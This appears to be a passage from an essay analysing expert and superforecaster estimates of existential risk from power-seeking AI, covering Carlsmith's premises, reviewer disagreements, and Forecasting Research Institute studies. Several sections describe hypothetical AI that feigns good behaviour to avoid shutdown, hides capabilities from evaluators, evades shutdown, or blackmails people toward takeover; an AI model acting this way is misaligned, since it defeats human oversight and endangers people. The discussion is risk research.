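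The twelve people who joined between the rounds could have produced much of the change by themselves, so it doesn't show that discussion persuaded people that AI was coming and that humanity could handle it. Nine of the original 21 had already given Disempowerment 5% or less. If all 33 people answered the question in the final round, eight newcomers at or below 5% would have been enough to bring the median down to 5% without any of the original reviewers changing their minds. For Catastrophe, nine newcomers at or below 40% would have been enough. Separating the effect of discussion from the effect of adding new people would require each person's final answers.

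ChatGPT also came out between the rounds, which may help explain the rise in Timelines but doesn't obviously explain why people became more confident about correction.

### The twelve other reviewers

The other reviewers answered nearly the same questions. Aschenbrenner (2021) and Garfinkel each explained their numbers at length in separate copies of the form *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and Carlsmith replied point by point. Soares preferred to restructure the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low.

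The table again uses percentages. The overall estimates are the reviewers' own and need not equal the product of their answers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
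| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | Over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
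| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99 | 50 | – | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |
| Median | 70 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 | 50 | 85 | 2.75 |

The other reviewers' answers are best compared with the superforecasters' first round, because both groups were answering alone. The two groups' medians are close on the first three premises, but the other reviewers' median is more than twice as high for High-Impact Failures and nearly four times as high for Disempowerment. The product of the other reviewers' medians is 8.9%, ten times the superforecasters' 0.89%. Disempowerment accounts for 57% of that gap, High-Impact Failures for 34%, and the two technical steps together for 8%.

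The other reviewers also disagreed about which premise was least likely. Excluding Soares, three gave their lowest probability to Alignment Difficulty, two each to Timelines, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, and one each to Incentives and Catastrophe. Even Kokotajlo's lowest answer was 75%.

Neither group was a random sample. Good Judgment chose people with excellent forecasting records, while Open Philanthropy asked people whose opinions it wanted, some of whom had worked on AI risk for years. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts of the report and discussed them with Carlsmith. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to over 77%, so their median of 2.75% depends heavily on who was asked. The difference on Disempowerment is still interesting because the two groups mostly agreed about the technology.

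Several objections concern what the premises leave out. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI systems voluntarily, and to the balance between aligned and misaligned systems. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on human bias. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, thought that in some futures where AI systems take power, humans should have given it to them anyway.

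### Low estimates from technical doubt

Garfinkel called Alignment Difficulty the most important point of disagreement. His answers of 15% on that premise and 30% on Timelines account for 69% of the gap between his product and Carlsmith's.

Garfinkel mainly criticises Carlsmith's point that almost any goal gives a planner a reason to seek power, known as instrumental convergence. He accepts that for most possible goals, the best plan would include harmful ways of gaining power, but he doubts that we can infer much from this about the systems people will actually train. A robot, for example, could be misaligned without seeking power. Suppose its trainers penalise it for anything resembling violence and for using doors marked as fire exits, but the training building has only one such door. In a new building, the robot might use the fire exits because it has learned to avoid only that one door,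 while still refusing to hurt anyone.

He also imagined a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on makes far more journeys possible, so it is the best choice for almost any goal about where the car should go. But people could easily train the car to leave the engine off by penalising it for doing otherwise. Adding hundreds of possible speeds would make the engine even more useful, but wouldn't make the training any harder.

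Garfinkel expects something similar with advanced systems. He argues that training could turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror only by passing through clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, which people would notice and penalise. He thinks it is an open question where an AI that kills everyone falls between an aeroplane crash, which engineers must work hard to prevent, and exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce.

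Carlsmith liked the examples, and said that training systems against power-seeking was one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that such training could reward a system that is only biding its time. An AI trained to do science might come to want knowledge above all else and behave well just to avoid being stopped. Rewarding its good behaviour would then reinforce those motives.

Garfinkel concedes that a system that plans internally might go through the worrying stages unseen, and says he feels fairly confused about how much planning adds to the risk. This is a big concession, because APS systems plan by definition and the toy car doesn't. His examples are good evidence that power-seeking isn't inevitable, but they give less support to a probability as low as 15%.

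The philosopher David Thorstad went much further, giving Alignment Difficulty 0.1%. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom combines the two in his account of instrumental convergence. The toy car example shows how the first claim can be true while the second is false. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one.

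Even if he is right about those defences, a weak argument for a claim isn't strong evidence against it. An estimate as low as 0.1% needs positive reasons to think that alignment will be easy. But Thorstad's low overall estimate doesn't depend on this premise alone. He also gave Incentives 20% and Disempowerment 0.5%, and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. If he had adopted Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty, the product of his estimates would still have been only about 0.009%.

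David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, had different technical doubts. He gave Timelines 10% and Alignment Difficulty 30%, partly because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding their goals much better. He also doubted that developers would teach an AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. But he had little faith in anyone's ability to control misaligned systems, and gave High-Impact Failures 95% and Disempowerment 75%. Assuming APS systems become feasible by 2070, his answers imply a 17% chance that they permanently disempower humanity, twice Carlsmith's 8%. His overall estimate was low because he thought the systems probably wouldn't exist by then.

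### Aschenbrenner's mixed case

Aschenbrenner estimated about 0.5%, close to Garfinkel, even though he accepted Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. He wrote that his two main disagreements were about correction and catastrophe, but his 25% for Timelines accounts for 42% of the gap with Carlsmith, more than Disempowerment (30%) or Catastrophe (28%). With Carlsmith's timelines, his estimate would have been about 1.3%.

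On correction, Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with objectionable goals, such as hostile states, and that competition keeps them in check. A misaligned system would appear in a world full of other AI systems, including some specialised in defending against hackers. Governments could stop shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres. For AI systems to take over, he thought, many of them would have to fail in the same way and keep up a joint deception for years. He also considered society too cautious about new technology, noting that no country had run human challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, even though they could have provided a vaccine months earlier.

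Carlsmith's main reply was that AI systems could hold each other in check without leaving humans any power, just as constant competition among humans hasn't helped chimpanzees. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones, so their failures can be correlated without any conspiracy. A trained system also wouldn't need a large share of the world's computing power to be dangerous, because most of the computing is needed for training.

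This reply seems right about competition, but it doesn't settle how long humans could hold their own with better security, control of chips and help from weaker AI. Carlsmith thinks these advantages would be a temporary fix at best. Aschenbrenner thought they would give humans enough time to find a proper fix, for example by pausing work on dangerous systems after a frightening accident and using safer AI to study alignment.

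His 50% for Catastrophe follows partly from this confidence. If people can stop AIs with terrible goals, the AIs they allow to take over will mostly be only slightly misaligned. He imagined a system that maximised economic output and neglected opera. He also thought AI systems might turn out to have better values than humans. But he had already said that his 20% for Disempowerment counted mostly catastrophic cases. Halving the probability for Catastrophe may therefore count some of the same optimism twice, and without the double counting his overall estimate could be closer to 1%.

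### The reviewers who expected correction to fail

Kokotajlo gave Disempowerment 95% and put the overall risk at 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%. His median date for APS systems was 2030, but Timelines accounts for only 3% of the gap between his product and the product of the superforecasters' first-round medians. Disempowerment accounts for 50% of the gap and High-Impact Failures for 28%.

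He thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, early failures bad enough to make people act but not bad enough to be fatal. He saw many ways that suitable warnings might never come, and he was pessimistic about the response if they did. Soares agreed, and expected society to respond so incompetently that humanity could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. Soares also thought that only a narrow range of AI capability would allow a system to do enormous damage and still be stoppable.

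The anonymous software engineer gave High-Impact Failures 10%, expecting smaller accidents to lead developers to fix the problem first, but gave Disempowerment 90% if a trillion-dollar failure happened anyway. AI Expert 6, one of the superforecasters, gave a similar pair of answers, 2% and 50%. The engineer's 10% reflects confidence that developers would correct problems, although sorting the premises by subject counts it under deployment.

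## The 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Some critics of the tournament thought the two sides had failed to agree because they hadn't debated AI for long enough or understood each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, who discussed only AI and spent many more hours on it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the participants learned each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts.

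The organisers chose 22 people who were likely to disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Because participants were selected this way, the gap between the groups does not show how far superforecasters and AI researchers disagree in general.

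Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had extra reading, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

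In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the arguments the other side gave for its own view. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, though people can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating its strength.

### The estimates before and after

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe much more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

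| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to political and regulatory responses to AI. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. Giving those futures more weight would not have justified a lower estimate under Carlsmith's definition.

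One sceptic estimated 0.2% when asked a single question, but their answers to a series of questions from Carlsmith produced a figure about a hundred times lower. After noticing this, they halved the 0.2% estimate and said they had been "hedging up" because the date was so far away and they disliked forecasting zero.

### What they expected AI to be able to do

The organisers also asked how likely various outcomes were by 2100. They defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. These are the median answers, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

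| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Someone develops it, but it isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| It is deployed, and well-being is above 8 out of 10 | 13.5% | 38% |
| It is deployed, and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people misuse AI deliberately | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
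| The population falls by more than half, short of extinction | 1% | 5% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |

The sceptics put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%, so disagreement about whether it will arrive this century explains none of the gap between their risk estimates. These forecasts are the study's best evidence against the idea that sceptics don't believe in advanced AI.

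The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, whether because it costs too much, because people decide against it or for some other reason. This was five times the concerned group's estimate. The sceptics still gave a 70% chance of wide deployment, compared with 84% in the concerned group. On a log scale, this difference accounts for only about 4% of the gap between the groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe. Almost all of the gap comes from their different estimates of what happens after deployment.

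The sceptics also gave a lower probability to a future with deployed AI and very high well-being, at 13.5% compared with the concerned group's 38%. The concerned group mostly expected AI to go either very well or very badly, whereas the sceptics expected something in between.

The groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The organisers interviewed some of the sceptics to find out why they expected powerful AI by 2100 but displacement only about 350 years later.

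The sceptics pointed out that the last 5% of domains might include many of the most important tasks, as with driverless cars. They expected physical abilities to lag behind cognitive ones, and thought AI might run out of useful training data. They also expected businesses and governments to take a long time to adopt AI. Their median forecast was a 2% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070, compared with 43% in the concerned group. The highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

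The dates are hard to interpret as forecasts of technical progress alone, because they also depend on what counts as AI displacing humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that represented their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two people who agree on how capable AI will be in 2100 could still give very different dates if they disagree about such cases.

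### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement about the risk. Two are technical: how long it will take to build AI far beyond human ability in every relevant domain, and how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction. The other two are how hard it will remain to kill everyone and how well society will respond.

Carlsmith's Timelines premise requires only APS systems, not far-superhuman AI, so the sceptics could accept it and still think that AI capable of defeating humanity was centuries away. Many of them expected such AI to need new conceptual breakthroughs or major advances in robotics. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

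The likelihood of dangerous goals falls under Alignment Difficulty. The concerned group put the probability of intentional extinction by AI at 12% and the sceptics put it at 0.02%, a larger ratio than on any other outcome in the survey. The sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. One compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but don't hunt down across the planet. Others thought that deception and violence had too many drawbacks to be attractive strategies, or that AI would learn human values from human data.

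The concerned participants thought an AI could harm people without hating them, because it might want the energy and materials they use or see them as a threat to its plans. One of them, Stella (all the names are aliases), also argued that building safe systems with limited goals wouldn't be enough. Someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and the limits that made the other systems safe might leave them unable to stop it.

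None of Carlsmith's six premises covers the difficulty of killing everyone, but it matters here because the definition of catastrophe is narrower. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. On a log scale, the gap on the 60% question was about two thirds of the final gap, and the step from mass death to extinction or permanent collapse accounted for the rest. This split is rough, partly because an extinction that took decades would count as an existential catastrophe without meeting the five-year condition.

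Society's response mainly affects whether problems are corrected, though it also affects what gets deployed. The sceptics expected dangers to become apparent early and people to react strongly. One of them, James, thought AI experts underrated guardrails that were "very good but not perfect". Several concerned participants thought economic and political incentives would push developers to continue before solving alignment, and one called the leading laboratories reckless.

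The list doesn't show how much each source contributes, because Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the sources from the forecasts and participants' comments and never asked for a probability at each step. Two of the four items are technical, but technical doubt could explain much more or much less than half of the gap. The list still complicates the Good Judgment result, in which Timelines and Alignment Difficulty contributed only 12% of the superforecasters' total doubt.

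Many sceptics thought that extinction required a long chain of unlikely events, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the other side. Many concerned participants thought instead that survival required such a chain. Soares had already raised this point about survival as an objection to Carlsmith's premises, and eight weeks of discussion didn't settle it. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to a technology that could change the world so much.

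### Scoring the cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen follows from those two answers and their overall estimate.

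The best crux for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Blake, a sceptic, gave this a 15% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
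|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

The disagreement score measures how much each person would gain by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right, with accuracy measured on a logarithmic scale. For two probabilities *a* and *b*, it works out as:

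disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × log₁₀[(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) ÷ (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*))]

The organisers weighted the two possible answers using the geometric mean of the odds implied by Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected score is then 0.4664 (22.2% of 0.6961 plus 77.8% of 0.4010). This is 5.35% lower than the current score, so resolving the crux would be expected to close about 5% of the disagreement.

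Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a reduction of 5.35%, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table with the same weights gives about 21.7 points instead, a reduction of only 4.6%. Either way, Blake and Yael should expect to be about one percentage point closer after learning the answer.

If evaluators find these abilities, Yael and Blake both become more worried and the gap between their views grows. The gap shrinks only if the evaluators find none of them, because Yael then becomes less worried while Blake's concern barely changes.

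The arithmetic also shows why a good crux is hard to find. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of the two estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, and the same is true of Blake's 0.20%. The expected gap narrows only because Yael thinks a positive finding is more likely than Blake does. If they had agreed on its probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. A crux could close most of the gap only if two people disagreed strongly about what would happen by 2030 but agreed about what it would mean for the risk. Few participants disagreed in that way.

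There are also less mathematical reasons. Seventy years of the forecast period will remain after 2030. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The same words may make a concerned forecaster imagine an AI resisting a powerful government while a sceptic imagines a technicality.

The crux would close more of the disagreement for some pairs, including about 23% of it between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, who was concerned. For other pairs, it would have no effect or widen the disagreement. Ume, who was concerned, would have lowered a 60% estimate to 3% after a positive finding. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them, so one that showed them openly was probably aligned.

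### What would change each group's mind

The other cruxes suggest what each group's estimate depended on. The overall medians at the start were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's superforecasters put AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
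| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

A solution to alignment would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics may already have expected someone to solve alignment, or have thought that society could cope without a solution. They may also have distrusted the judges, whom the concerned group would choose. Their unchanged median therefore doesn't show that alignment was irrelevant to their low estimates. It would have been more useful to ask how they would react to strong evidence that alignment was impossible.

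The question about escalating disasters produced the largest rise in the sceptics' median, to 13 times its starting value. The second disaster would have to happen within three years of the first and do at least $10 billion of damage or kill at least 100,000 people. It would suggest both that AI was dangerous and that people had failed to respond adequately to a clear warning. This fits the Good Judgment finding that superforecasters relied heavily on people correcting problems, although one question isn't enough to tell how much each reason contributed to the rise.

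Such answers can change with the time spent on them. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if escalating disasters happened rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but fell to 17% when they spent an hour on it. Some may have thought longer about how governments would react to the first disaster.

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the outcome would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than planning to follow people they trusted.

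The institute had also been looking for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The interviewers asked which plausible events would most change each person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then used eight superforecasters' answers to measure how informative each question was, as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction.

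The superforecasters' top question, which scored 6.3%, combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response. The second, at 3.6%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights or access to essentials by 2030, for example by stopping 5% of a country's voters from voting in an election. Both questions concern harm that people have failed to prevent, and the first also includes a failure to correct it.

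The experts also found the question about rights informative, along with whether developers would have to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 because it sought power, and whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. The last question combines building AGI with aligning it, because the answer would also be yes if nobody had built AGI. The experts gave more weight to alignment and advanced capabilities, while the superforecasters gave more to concrete harms. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the samples were small. The experts were also much more worried than the superforecasters, so the difference in emphasis may come from their opinions about AI rather than their training.

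### Delay or safety

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer together. The organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or median well-being below 4 out of 10. The median country scored about 5.7 on the same well-being scale in 2020–2022.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
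| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 40%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives a total close to 40% for both groups. The concerned group put about 90% of its total before 2100, and the sceptics only about a fifth. So the sceptics' figures for this century are low in large part because they expect a bad outcome to take longer. James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the next few centuries rather than this one.

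The groups probably disagreed about which disasters to expect, as well as when. In the survey of outcomes by 2100, about 86% of the sceptics' risk came from low well-being, and more than half of their total risk came from people deliberately misusing AI, for instance to run a surveillance state. Extinction made up less than 1% of the sceptics' risk and about two thirds of the concerned group's. The organisers didn't ask which outcomes participants expected after 2100, so the sceptics' later risk could also consist mostly of low well-being and misuse.

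The sceptics may therefore have expected AI to be dangerous eventually without ever expecting it to kill everyone. If faster progress moved all the risk they expected in the 22nd century into this one, their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 would rise from 7.6% to about 20%, more than half of the concerned group's 35%. But their estimate of the chance of extinction could remain far below the concerned group's.

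## How the near-term predictions turned out

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-run questions now have answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 of them, about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. (The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.)

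### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

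The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. If a quantity was 40 last year and is 43 now, the no-change rule predicts 43 for next year and the trend rule predicts 46. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

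The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions give forecasters little chance to show that they can predict large changes, which is the ability that matters most in the argument about AI. The overall score also hid large differences between subjects.

### The misses on AI

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results AI achieved on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

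| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

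The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, so AI systems took three years to do what superforecasters thought would take thirteen.

The four results should raise our trust in the experts' picture of AI progress, but how much depends on whether the results are independent. If they were, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depend on how fast the same kind of system improved, and two of them are mathematics tests. If we treat them as a single observation with a typical ratio of 2.8, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now be about 74% confident in the experts. The right answer is between these extremes, and I think much nearer the second.

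Superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Here, as on AI, superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did. That is a sensible habit for people who forecast many subjects, since most things change slowly, but it made their AI forecasts less accurate.

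### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

The institute then divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the best forecasters had been consistently less worried, this would have been a good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3%.

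A superforecaster's short-run record adds little support to their low estimate, because equally accurate people gave much higher ones. The experts' better results on AI don't show that their 3% estimate is right either. In reciprocal scoring, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. That evidence is weakened because the participants who were most accurate about real events, a more direct test of skill, did not tend to give lower estimates.

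A null result from 38 questions is weak evidence against a link between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk. Luck has a large effect on so few answers, most of the questions weren't about AI, and the participants were all fairly good forecasters, so differences in skill are hard to detect.

More questions resolve in 2030, but even those may provide little evidence about which group is more accurate. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the specialists gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99% ÷ 91%). For extinction by 2030, the two forecasts were 0.0001% and 0.02%, so humanity's survival will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0002. Forecasters who give low probabilities to disasters can be right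 for decades without producing much evidence that they are more accurate than forecasters who give higher ones.

### Extending a short-range record to 2100

There is still a reasonable case for trusting superforecasters about the distant future. They start from how often similar things have happened and are careful about how sure they are, and neither habit is obviously less useful over longer periods. Someone who forecasts next year's elections well this way will probably forecast the 2040s better than most people would. No rival group has a better long-range record, so the alternative may be to trust people whose forecasting skill nobody has measured.

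Some of Philip Tetlock's earlier work supports this. Before the Good Judgment Project, he asked political experts for forecasts between one and 25 years ahead. An Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasting found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. The drop was smaller than the reviewer had expected from the common claim that Tetlock's results prove accuracy falls to the level of chance after about five years.

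Five years is still much shorter than the time left until 2100, though, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with even shorter horizons. The same review found no good test of forecasts made at least ten years in advance. Past forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many of their predictions were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, some forecasters predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or just widespread vaccination against several common diseases.

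The superforecasters' habits also depend on past cases and feedback. A forecaster can look up how often governments fall, but there are no past cases of a species building machines more capable than itself. People improve by finding out that they were wrong, and nobody gets that feedback about 2100. The tournament results suggest that the superforecasters' advantage may disappear much sooner than that. After three years, they had no overall lead over the experts and did worse on AI.

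AI forecasters provide another reason for doubt, because forecasters seem able to do well on ordinary questions and still give very different answers about AI catastrophe. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September, four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100. That is almost six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Four years of news could explain much of the difference, but the models' forecasts also differed from one another on the same day, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

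Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, including conditional ones. The same question is open for human superforecasters, and five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional. The short-range record seems to me a good reason to read superforecasters' arguments carefully, but a poor reason to accept a figure like 0.38% without those arguments.

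### Where superforecasters stand in 2026

The institute now regularly surveys superforecasters, AI experts and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress than its experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, while the experts expected this by 2030. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they may expect slower progress than the tournament's AI specialists would today.

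Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

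The panel's most recent risk forecasts, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies a probability of about 18% by then. A single bad accident could kill 50 people, so the 70% is compatible with a very low estimate of extinction risk.

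The institute's summary gives medians only for the experts on the risk of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference resembles the effect of assuming AGI in the survey after the tournament. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

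Superforecasters accepted that AI is progressing fast but remained more optimistic than the experts about AI in general. About 70% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

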